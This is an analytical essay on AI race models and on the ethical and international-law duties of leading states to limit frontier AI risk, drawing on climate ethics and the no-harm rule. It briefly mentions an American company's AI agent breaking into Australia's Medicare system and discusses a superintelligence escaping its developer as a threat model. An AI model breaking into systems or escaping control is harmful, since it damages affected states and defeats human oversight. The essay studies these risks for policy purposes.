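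The alarming numbers depend heavily on enmity (e). If a government expected a disaster to cause extinction, but expected only to lose influence if a rival succeeded, its e would be close to zero. The danger would then almost vanish if teams knew either every team's capability or none of them. Enmity would be near 1 only if leaders thought defeat was about as bad as extinction, as some might in wartime. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

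### What later models change

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the state with the higher score will probably win but may not. When the states' positions are public, those that learn they are far apart compete less hard, while those that learn they are close cut their safety spending. The first effect is usually stronger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Einstein's later comment on the atomic bomb illustrates the first effect. He wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

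The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to each other's restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. A firm that runs ahead of safety research risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back, and if it is high, only holding back is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This is a good reason to doubt that secrecy makes races safer. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

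It also matters whether each side would race whatever the other did. According to Martin, the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each fears that its rival would take advantage of a slowdown. But at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and describe the problem, when risk is high, as one of coordination, in which each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. In their model, if each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be a fanatic who never stops, and stopping takes time to detect, both race until disaster strikes.

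Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a loss of control must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. Pausing here means proceeding more slowly and safely, so a pausing state can still win. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0. For evenly matched states in a fairly predictable race, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is worse than about −1.6, and that a state should pause even while its rival races if a catastrophe is worse than about −8.9. Between those values, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

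Extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A government that accepted the 15% figure should therefore refuse to race, so governments that race presumably think the risk is much lower or have not weighed it this way. The formulas also give the leading state more reason to be careful than a follower has. If one state would win an equal race 88% of the time, it should pause even if its rival races once a catastrophe is worse than about −1.4. The weaker state would not join a pause until a catastrophe was worse than about −3.6. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with participants who were behind choosing unsafe development more often, though people playing a game may not behave as governments would.

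In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the externality from that of the contest for the prize. In the model, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of that gap. Removing the externality first makes the contest look less important, and averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to the contest. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's share falls to 44%. The exact figures mean little because the main inputs come from a scenario, not measurements.

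Gan's result is that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. A company can fairly give this as a reason not to slow down alone. The US government cannot use the same excuse for its domestic race, because it could bind all the American labs at once, so its real difficulty is foreign competition.

### Would development move abroad?

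Relocation occurs when AI development moves to a laxer state in response to stricter rules elsewhere. The relocation rate is the development gained abroad divided by the development lost at home. If a rule reduces a state's frontier development by 100 units and other states gain 30 as a result, the relocation rate is 30% and the world loses 70 units. If the foreign work is twice as risky per unit, those 30 units add as much risk as 60 units at home, so the rule still reduces total risk. The rule makes the world less safe only if the foreign work is more than about 3.3 times as risky per unit.

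No one seems to have measured this rate for frontier AI, but economists have studied the same problem in climate policy for decades. When one country makes carbon expensive, some emissions move abroad because factories relocate or foreign competitors gain customers. In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) found that models predict leakage rates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Rates can be negative because clean technology also spreads abroad. Predicted leakage falls by nearly five percentage points for each additional 10 percentage points of world emissions that a scheme covers.

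Measured leakage is usually lower than these predictions. The OECD's *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* used manufacturing data from 49 countries between 2000 and 2020 and estimated a median rate of about 3% and an average of 14%, with significantly higher rates in small open economies. But an analysis published by VoxEU found that heavily polluting activity rose outside the EU as regulated industries inside it cut their emissions. *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, attributes the limited evidence of leakage to low carbon prices and protective measures, and adds that factories are hard to move. If mild rules and special protections have kept leakage low, strict AI rules could cause more of it.

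Frontier AI companies may be even harder to move than factories. The AI safety group Redwood Research argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that the president could stop them from leaving without new legislation. Export controls cover their chips, and emergency economic powers would let the president freeze assets and block transactions. A company that left anyway would need new data centres, chip suppliers and banks. Redwood Research concludes that American companies cannot credibly threaten to leave.

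Companies known to have avoided AI rules have mostly done so in cheaper ways than moving a laboratory. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, although such delays have generally become less common across companies. Europeans went without these products, but no research moved. Companies can move more easily within the United States. PYMNTS reports that the software company Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in 2026, after telling investors that Colorado's AI law might burden its business. A sponsor of the law called threats to leave "a scare tactic". Palantir's filings do not prove that it left because of the law.

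The United States has a weaker excuse for lax rules than a smaller country would. A British or French government could reasonably fear that a strict rule would send its few frontier researchers to California, but an American rule would reach most of the world's leading AI companies and computers. Some development could still shift to China if Chinese companies grew to fill the gap, though their shortage of chips would limit how fast they could do so.

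### The least careful capable state

One state's care may achieve little if another state that can build superintelligence is careless. Suppose one state has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe and another has a 20% chance. If these risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.80, or 20.8%. The total would fall only to 20% if the careful state gave up AI entirely, but to about 2% if the careless state became as careful as the other. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Cutting carbon emissions is different, because a tonne saved counts the same in any country.

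States that cannot build such a system do not add to this risk, however lax their laws. The leader will probably reach each dangerous capability first, so for some months its own care may be all that matters. Its discoveries then help others catch up. In a second model, from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and the rest from its own research. The 81% figure comes from fitting the model to a scenario, but if it is even roughly right, a leader that races also speeds up the rivals it fears.

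Keeping a rival just behind can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that may deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are highly hostile and the weaker one is close behind, the weaker state cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the weaker state catches up. If the weaker state is far behind or only moderately hostile, it holds back unless it catches up.

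### Would someone worse build it?

Many opponents of a pause argue that restraint by a leading state would let someone worse take the lead. Roussel and colleagues cite a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The writer pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by over $53 billion. Martin describes a broader fatalism in the industry, the belief that any technology that can be invented eventually will be.

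In Gan's second model, a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops completely, because the follower slows down as it has less left to copy. With as much compute as the leader, the follower would need only 4.4 months. A leader could therefore spend some months on safety without losing its place, but could not pause alone for years.

Taking more care can be worth a real chance of losing the lead. Suppose that a leading state that rushes has a 10% chance of being overtaken, and that its own system would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time and its rival's 25% of the time. The total risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 25% = 20.5%. If more care cuts the leader's own risk to 5% but lets the rival win 40% of the time, the total is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%. More care therefore makes a catastrophe 7.5 points less likely and a safe victory for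 the rival 22.5 points more likely. The leader benefits if a catastrophe is more than three times as bad as that victory. Extinction would easily be bad enough, but a recoverable accident might not be.

The argument against restraint is strongest when the leader slows down late in development. Gan finds that some domestic safety rules make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but increase the global risk of one if the follower keeps racing. These rules slow the leader then, so the follower can catch up just when AI is most dangerous. A leader might do better to slow down earlier, or to make its restraint depend on its rival's.

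"Worse" also depends on who is judging. A Chinese official can make the same argument about the United States, and if both governments accept it, both will race. People in Nairobi or São Paulo might prefer one winner to the other, but they would gain much less from an American or Chinese victory than Americans or Chinese would, and would lose just as much from extinction. In Gan's model, a mutual pause leaves both rivals better off than a race, although each would still be tempted to cheat in secret.

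## Moral grounds for greater obligations

A government can have a duty to be careful even when it has little incentive to be. The closest existing arguments for such a duty come from climate ethics, because carbon emissions, like AI development, enrich some countries while endangering others. In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that three ordinary principles of fairness all imply that rich industrial states should initially pay for protecting the global environment, whoever does the work. At least four arguments for greater obligations apply to AI, but they give different duties to different states.

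### Creating the risk

Whoever creates a serious risk for other people should control it. A leading state helps create such a risk when it allows companies on its territory to build systems they may be unable to control. It should therefore make sure the companies keep the risk very low, even if this is expensive.

Shue starts from the rule that children should clean up their own messes. The rule discourages messes that do more harm than good. It is also fair, because someone who says "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" treats the other person as a servant. If a state has gained by imposing burdens on others without their consent, Shue thinks those others may demand that it take on extra burdens at least as large as its unfair advantage. That duty arises from harm already done, but with superintelligence the duty has to be mainly one of prevention, because a permanent loss of control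 might leave nobody to clean up or be compensated.

The owners of early coal-burning factories could not have known that they were warming the planet. Shue argues that their ignorance makes it unfair to punish them, but not to hold them responsible for the damage. AI companies and their governments cannot plead ignorance, since the heads of several leading companies have warned of the danger.

The costs of a risk include more than the damage. *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (Caney, 2005) distinguishes the cost of causing less climate change from the cost of coping with it. For AI, the cost of causing less risk is mostly the revenue and speed that a company gives up by developing more cautiously. The cost of coping includes what hospitals, banks and governments spend to protect themselves from other people's AI systems. Australia paid to investigate the Medicare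 breach and secure its data, although an American company's agent had broken in. If those who create a risk should bear its costs, Australia had a fair claim to be repaid, at least for the costs that its own faulty website did not cause.

It is hard to say exactly who creates the risk from frontier AI. Taiwanese factories make the chips using machines from the Dutch company ASML, researchers from dozens of countries supply the ideas, workers in Nairobi have labelled training data, and customers everywhere provide the revenue. If all of them create the risk, the argument no longer applies specifically to leading states. A better test is who decides whether a dangerous training run goes ahead and which precautions to take. The developer makes those decisions, and its government could overrule it. ASML's engineers make the run possible but have no say in either decision. ASML still bears some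 responsibility, as does anyone who sells a powerful tool knowing how the buyer will use it.

### Profiting from the risk

A pension fund in Oslo that owns shares in Nvidia has no say in how companies train their models, but it gains if they train more. It seems unfair to keep the gains from a dangerous activity and leave the costs to others. Leading states gain the most from frontier AI, so they should pay for much of the work of preventing a disaster. Other states that profit should contribute too, even if they created none of the risk. Shue returned to this theme in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015), criticising governments that want "exclusive national ownership of all benefits" while the whole planet bears the costs of carbon pollution.

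But people in other countries also benefit from AI. When rich states said this about industrialisation, Shue answered that poor countries had paid for most of what they received, often by going into debt. That answer is weaker for AI, because companies give away capable models and let people use chatbots for free. Dividing the cost of prevention in proportion to the gains would be fairer. Suppose prevention costs $10 billion a year, and Americans receive 60% of the net gains from AI, Chinese people 20% and everyone else 20%. The United States would owe $6 billion, China $2 billion and the rest of the world $2 billion. The real shares are unknown, and the value of free chatbots to their users is especially hard to estimate.

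Profiting from AI gives a state a good reason to pay for preventing the risk, but a poor reason to take charge of prevention. A state could tax its AI companies heavily, spend the money on safety research and still let a reckless project continue.

### Being able to prevent the harm

A passer-by who can easily pull a drowning child out of a pond should do so, even if somebody else pushed the child in. Similarly, states that can prevent a global catastrophe with only modest sacrifice should do so, whoever caused the danger. The United States can do more than any other country, so it should do the most.

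Shue defends a related principle about money, that those with the most resources should normally contribute the most to a common effort. In his example, three people have $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, and the third needs $750 to survive. A flat contribution of one-third is unfair because it leaves the first two with $6,000 and $2,000 but the third with $600, which is too little to live on.

A country's wealth and its power to prevent harm do not always go together. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) listed ability to pay separately from opportunity to reduce emissions when it proposed criteria for dividing climate duties. Norway, for example, is very rich but controls almost nothing that frontier AI developers need, while the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines that nobody else sells.

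The Blog of the APA's *Introducing Climate Ethics* (2021) points out that it is less clear why anyone owes duties based on ability, since these are not linked to causation. It adds that the principle might discourage valuable activities that make someone better able to pay. The drowning child example is a fairly good answer to the first worry, since most people think a passer-by who did not cause the danger still owes the child help. The second worry is more serious for AI. If ability creates duties, Britain took on extra ones by setting up its AI Security Institute, while an equally rich neighbour that built no such expertise did not. Shue says of progressive contributions that people need some incentive to produce, but not the largest possible one. A slightly weaker incentive to accumulate AI power might even be welcome, but not a weaker incentive to learn how to test models.

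One solution is to assign responsibility first to those who created the problem, and then to assign what remains according to ability. Caney (2009) defends such a combination for climate change. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that it ignores whether emissions are easy or hard to avoid, and that it requires very little of poor people even when they created the problem. Both objections matter for AI. A family may have to burn coal to stay warm, but nobody has to train a superintelligence to meet such a basic need. And poverty should not excuse a state that knowingly hosted a reckless laboratory.

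### Having no say

People should have some say over whether others expose them to a grave risk. Nearly everyone outside the United States and China has no real say over frontier AI, though a disaster could kill them. The two governments therefore wrong these people if they allow a grave risk to continue without giving them a say or some other adequate justification. Money alone would not remedy this, because the complaint is about who decides.

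Raising concerns about AI at the UN gives foreign leaders no control over training runs in California. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised such concerns during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, argues in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that the many summits on AI have produced a system that marginalises many developing countries' priorities.

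Strictly requiring consent from everyone put at risk would forbid almost everything. Drivers endanger pedestrians and airlines endanger people on the ground without asking them. Even if each of 100,000 people were 99.99% likely to agree to some risk, the chance that all would agree is 0.9999^100,000, or about one in 22,000. With eight billion people, somebody would always veto any new technology.

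The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested a more workable test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes, because most pedestrians also ride in cars or buy goods delivered by lorry, they can vote on speed limits, and drivers must carry insurance. Frontier AI does much worse, because Kenya does not expose California to any comparable risk in return, Kenyans cannot vote on American safety rules, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. The system might still work to Kenyans' advantage if the risk were small and the benefits reaching them were large, but that would need to be shown.

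Slowing AI down also affects people who have not agreed to it. A pause might delay a drug that would have saved a patient's life, and that patient might object. Most people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to invent a cure, though utilitarians would count the deaths equally. It is unclear, too, who can consent for a country. Kenya's government might accept a high risk in exchange for data centres that mostly benefited its officials, and many Americans would say that they have not been consulted either.

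### Five states compared

The table applies the four arguments to two leading states, a supplier, a rich user of AI and a poorer one.

| State | Creating the risk | Profiting | Able to prevent harm | Having no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of it; must supervise its developers | Gains most; should pay most | More than anyone; should also lead on joint rules | Must give outsiders a voice |
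| China | A large part; must supervise its developers, including those that publish models | Gains much; should pay a good deal | Great power at home, less abroad | Must give outsiders a voice |
| Netherlands | Indirectly, through ASML | Gains from ASML's sales; should help to pay | Unusually great for its size; should use its control of exports | Mostly owed a voice |
| Australia | Very little | Gains mainly as a user; should pay a little | Can secure its own systems and help to fund testing | Owed a voice |
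| Kenya | Almost none | Gains little; owes little | Can police misuse at home, with help | Owed a voice |

Under each of Shue's principles, the same states bear the greatest duties on climate change, because those that polluted most also became rich. For AI, only the United States ranks first on every ground for a duty. China ranks second on most of them, whether or not it counts as a developing country. The Netherlands is the most unusual case because it bears little responsibility for creating risk but has more power to slow frontier development than countries many times its size. Australia is as developed as the Netherlands but has far smaller obligations.

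The arguments also differ in how much sacrifice they can justify. If frontier development is too dangerous to continue, a state that creates the risk must stop, however much it loses by doing so. A duty to help usually requires less sacrifice. Few people think the passer-by at the pond must give up both legs to save the child, and the Netherlands could similarly refuse to ruin its economy over a danger it did not create.

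### Common but differentiated responsibilities

International environmental law has a principle for dividing duties unequally, called common but differentiated responsibilities. All states share a duty, but how much each owes depends on its contribution to the problem and its capacity to address it. Governments first set this out in Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, at the UN's 1992 environment summit. Developed countries acknowledged a special responsibility there because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command".

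The legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, traces how states have argued over both bases since then. The UN climate convention, negotiated at the same time, added the words "respective capabilities" and included a call for developed countries to take the lead. Its main article on the principle left out developed countries' greater contribution to the damage. The United States had proposed several changes to weaken the principle because it worried that the principle might become binding law elsewhere.

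The convention divided countries by listing the developed ones in annexes. These lists roughly matched the membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but no formula determined them, and governments largely chose whether to be listed. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only listed countries had to meet targets for cutting emissions, so China and India had none.

This became harder to defend as their economies grew. Developed countries wanted the principle to follow current economic conditions, while large developing emitters wanted to stay off the lists. Both had a point. Developed countries produced 57% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries produced 0.4%, but China had by then become the largest annual emitter. The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the dispute by dropping the lists and adding the phrase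 "in the light of different national circumstances". Each side could interpret the phrase as it liked, and countries could decide for themselves whether they were developed.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, removed some of this ambiguity in an advisory opinion on climate change. It said that past emissions, current emissions and capabilities all matter, and that a country's status can change. It described a spectrum with developed states at one end, the least developed at the other, and states that have progressed considerably since 1992 in between. Judge Xue Hanqin of China objected that the middle group would contain 110 countries and had no "specific and credible criteria". Rajamani replies that the treaties have no such criteria for any group. The court also held that the principle creates no new obligations by itself but helps interpret existing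 ones.

### Applying the principle to AI

The principle is not limited to the environment. The law professor Christopher Stone (2004) wrote that the "common" part covers all shared global risks, including threats to peace and public health. Around the time of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of an early proposal to revive the principle for AI. The proposal dealt with AI and climate change, not loss of control.

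The Beijing-based World Internet Conference made a fuller proposal in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). It calls for states to share responsibility according to their "development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation", and names the climate convention's principle as a model. It also calls for leading developers to assess and govern the risks of frontier models, and for people affected by the models to have a right to supervise them. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies and from universities abroad.

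The three criteria conflict in China's case. China has very high technological capacity, but its government still calls it a developing country. If development level took priority, the second most important leading state might get lighter duties, and the climate dispute would start again. Capacity is a better guide to who should prevent a catastrophe, while development level is more useful for deciding who should receive money and training.

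To apply the principle to AI, governments would need a measure to replace tonnes of carbon. The obvious candidates are the computing power that a country's developers use and the abilities of their best models. The climate lists of countries lasted for decades, but governments would have to update an AI list at least once a year because one strong model can move a country close to the frontier within months. "Developing" is also too broad a category. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes wide gaps in AI capability among developing countries and treats small Pacific and Caribbean states as a separate type.

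Poorer states would also want something in return. Shue compares a climate deal that ignores poverty to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help mend your roof, without promising to feed him. The comparison fits superintelligence less well, because superintelligence could harm poorer states too. Still, a government with hungry citizens has good reason to put feeding them ahead of a speculative danger. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 asked for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and for shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that have few. UNCTAD has suggested a global AI centre modelled on the one that helps developing countries obtain climate technology.

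A rival approach avoids sorting countries. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes a narrow binding agreement on the most dangerous systems, in which "safety rules should follow what systems can do, not who built them". American and Chinese developers would face identical rules, which Stauffacher thinks rivals would accept more easily. He takes the model from banking, where governments agreed after 2008 on special standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system, and left most other rules to each country. He also thinks most states would reject the agreement without a credible promise of access to AI, because the leaders would seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

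In practice, applying the same rules to every state is closer to giving leading states greater obligations than it seems. Identical rules for frontier systems would place nearly all the work on the United States and China, because countries such as Kenya have no such systems to regulate. But these rules would not determine who pays for inspections or whether the Netherlands should restrict exports, so governments would have to divide those duties in some other way.

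### How AI differs from carbon

Carbon dioxide from a Victorian factory is still warming the planet, but an AI model from 2022 does little harm today. AI therefore has no equivalent of the long record of emissions from which to calculate what each state owes. This removes one of the harder problems in climate ethics, whether people owe anything for what their great-grandparents did. Shue, for example, has to argue that Belgians born in 1975 still benefit from the industry of earlier generations. With AI, the people who took the risks are mostly still in charge. But the lack of a long record weakens any claim that leading states already owe a large debt, so their duty is mainly to control what they build next.

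States can have duties over frontier AI even though private companies build it. Private companies also own many of the world's power stations and oil wells, and climate treaties still place duties on states. A government can supervise a handful of AI developers more easily than millions of drivers and factories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, concluded that primary responsibility should stay with developers and those who govern them. It also warned that competition could weaken both, if companies that fear losing ground press governments for looser rules. A company's duty does not cancel its government's, just as an inspector should still check a factory that is responsible for its own fence.

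How widely AI's benefits are shared matters more, because it can affect whether the risk is fair. Suppose AI would make the rest of someone's life 5% better but has a 2% chance of ending it. On a simple calculation the person should accept, since 0.98 × 1.05 is about 1.03, which is more than 1. If the improvement is only 1%, the person should refuse, since 0.98 × 1.01 is about 0.99. A leading state can therefore justify exposing people in Kenya to somewhat more risk if they get much more of the benefit. Many obstacles currently make this harder. The World Internet Conference reports that AI chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as developed ones, relative to income. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists economic growth and technological independence among the reasons to share more. However, the calculation leaves out future generations,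 who would lose everything if humanity went extinct.

The most important difference is the weakest-link problem, because one exempted state could defeat everyone else's efforts. If Kenya were exempt, for example, a developer could move there to use the exemption. The World Internet Conference calls this the "barrel effect", after the barrel that holds water only up to its shortest stave, and its own proposal for differentiated duties would have to respect that limit. States could still differ in how much they pay and how much help they get, and poorer ones could have more time to set up inspections, much as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries extra years. But no state, however poor, could be allowed to host an uncontrolled superintelligence project.

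### Duties to citizens first

Many people deny that a government owes foreigners anything like this. American voters choose their government and pay for it, so they can reasonably expect it to put their safety and prosperity first. If caution delayed new medicines or let China take the lead, Americans would bear much of the burden for the sake of people who pay no American taxes. Some philosophers add that states have no duty to help one another, only a duty not to do harm. Shue does not think borders matter so much, though he grants that the philosopher Richard Miller has made a powerful version of this objection.

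Even on that view, states must not endanger others. Parents may spend their money on their own children rather than the neighbours', but they may not speed through the neighbourhood to get their children to school on time. Shue finds the appeal to borders especially weak when a state's own activities caused the problem. The objection is therefore strongest against duties based on profit or ability. The United States might be entitled to refuse to buy chips for Kenya but still have to stop its companies from exposing Kenyans to a serious risk of death.

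Partiality toward citizens also has little effect when the possible harm is global. Suppose the US government values a foreigner's life at a tenth of an American's. There are nearly eight billion foreigners and about 340 million Americans, so the deaths of all the foreigners would still count for more than twice as much as the deaths of all the Americans. They would count for less only if the government valued a foreigner's life at less than about a twenty-third of an American's.

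The leading state could better justify racing as self-defence. If China would otherwise build a dangerous system first, the US government might say that racing protects Americans and that the risk to everyone else is a regrettable side effect. People accept some danger to bystanders in a defensive war, but usually only if the defence is necessary, likely to work, and proportionate to the threat in the harm it does to bystanders. An American race would meet these conditions only if it made a catastrophe or a Chinese conquest much less likely than an attempt at mutual restraint would. A country such as Kenya, which threatens nobody in this contest, can fairly ask for evidence that it would.

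## The duty not to harm other states

Under the long-standing no-harm rule in international law, a state must not let activities on its territory or under its control cause significant harm to other states. The rule binds states without a treaty because it is part of customary international law, which arises from what states consistently do out of a sense of legal obligation. No international court appears to have applied it to AI. It is still the strongest legal basis for asking more of leading states, because a state owes more care when an activity is more dangerous and when the state is more able to control it.

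### Where the rule comes from

The rule's best-known early case is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between Canada and the United States. From the 1920s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In its 1941 award, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It ordered the smelter to stop causing damage and set limits on its emissions. Although Canada did not own the smelter, the tribunal held that Canada had a duty to make sure the smelter complied.

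In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. Two British destroyers had struck the mines in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge, since Albania watched the channel closely. Every state, the judges wrote, has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. They added that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but that a victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because it can rarely get direct evidence from inside another state. Victims of AI agents would also need to rely on circumstantial evidence, because most of the evidence is in the developer's logs.

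In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about a mill that Uruguay had allowed a Finnish company to build on the river between the two countries. The court found that Uruguay had broken a treaty with Argentina by authorising the works before informing their joint river commission. But Argentina failed to prove unlawful pollution, and the mill stayed open. The court also held that states must assess the environmental impact of industrial projects that may do significant harm across a border, even if no treaty requires it.

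A superintelligence would threaten every country at once, unlike a smelter whose fumes damage a few farms downwind. In the climate proceedings that ended in July 2025, some governments argued that the duty not to harm other states covers only direct harm from one state to another, not cumulative, global processes. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument and held that the duty also applies to "global environmental concerns". A risk can therefore fall under the duty even if it threatens every country.

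However, the court was discussing the environment, and a break-in at a government website is not environmental damage. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, reply that the rule began in disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, long before governments worried about the global environment. *Corfu Channel* was about naval mines. The rule therefore plausibly covers AI, but a leading state could still insist that its modern, demanding version applies only to pollution and similar harms.

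### The 2001 articles on prevention

The *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, are the fullest statement of what a careful state must do. The General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2023), and states have not turned them into a treaty. Some parts, such as the duty of care and the duty to assess risks, restate customary international law, but a government could more easily deny that the detailed procedures bind it.

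The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real and measurable effect on, for example, health, industry or property. The Commission considers the probability and size of the harm together and expressly includes activities with a low probability of causing disaster. A government therefore cannot ignore a risk of catastrophe just because it is unlikely.

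A company that wants to start such an activity must first get permission from the state of origin, meaning the state where the activity takes place or that otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it. Activities that began before the state adopted the articles need permission too. Before deciding, the government must have an assessment of the possible harm to people, property and the environment in other countries. The company may carry out the assessment, but the Commission expects the government to appoint a public or private body to evaluate it, and to accept responsibility for that body's conclusions. If the company breaks the terms of its permission, the government must act, and end the activity if necessary.

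If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the government must notify the states the activity may affect and send them the technical information behind the assessment. It must then wait up to six months for their response before authorising the activity. It may withhold information to protect national security or industrial secrets, but must share as much as it can. If any of the states requests it, they then consult and look for a fair balance between the activity's benefits and the danger to others. If they cannot agree, the state of origin may go ahead while taking the others' interests into account. The Commission deliberately gave the others no veto. In an emergency, the state of origin must warn them "without delay and by the most expeditious means".

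The articles could exclude much of AI because they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policy, so it required that the activity have a physical quality and that the harm result from that quality. In the Commission's example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons will explode by accident, but not the possibility that an army will use the weapons.

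This example suggests a distinction between loss of control and misuse. A superintelligence that escaped its developer would resemble the accidental explosion, because the danger would come from the system itself. A criminal who used a published model to attack a hospital would be more like the army. But the comparison is imperfect even for loss of control, because explosives are dangerous because of their chemistry, while an AI model is dangerous mainly because of what it computes, rather than the data centre's heat or electricity. Lawyers thinking about dams and chemical plants in 2001 may not have regarded what a model computes as a physical quality.

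Coco and Dias argue that the customary rule is broader than the articles. They note that the special rapporteur who led the Commission's early work on the topic wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to confine it to ecological questions. They also find that states have treated some non-physical harms as relevant, including lost revenue, the cost of relocating people and anxiety about possible nuclear damage. These examples are fairly scattered, so the point remains open. The limit to physical harm is a much bigger problem for a claim about stolen data than for one about a power grid that an AI system has shut down.

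### How much care a state owes

The no-harm rule requires due diligence. A state must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, but it does not guarantee that no harm will occur. The Commission describes this as the care expected of "a good Government", one with adequate laws and enough money and staff to monitor dangerous activities. It must keep up with new technology and actively look for activities that might be dangerous. It must also regulate private companies and enforce the rules, but it does not have to run their operations. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry carefully enough.

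States must take more care when an activity is more dangerous. The Commission says ultrahazardous activities need stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement. The International Court of Justice called the required standard "stringent" in its climate opinion, and Foster (2025) explains in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that the standard rises with the probability and seriousness of harm. The court based its strict standard on evidence it considered indisputable. Superintelligence might do far worse damage than climate change, but scientists disagree much more about how likely that damage is.

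States with more capacity must also take more care. The court held that the measures a state must take vary with its capabilities, and the Commission expects more of a state with a developed economy and experienced institutions. A poor state may be held to a lower standard, but even the poorest must exercise some vigilance over hazardous activities on its territory.

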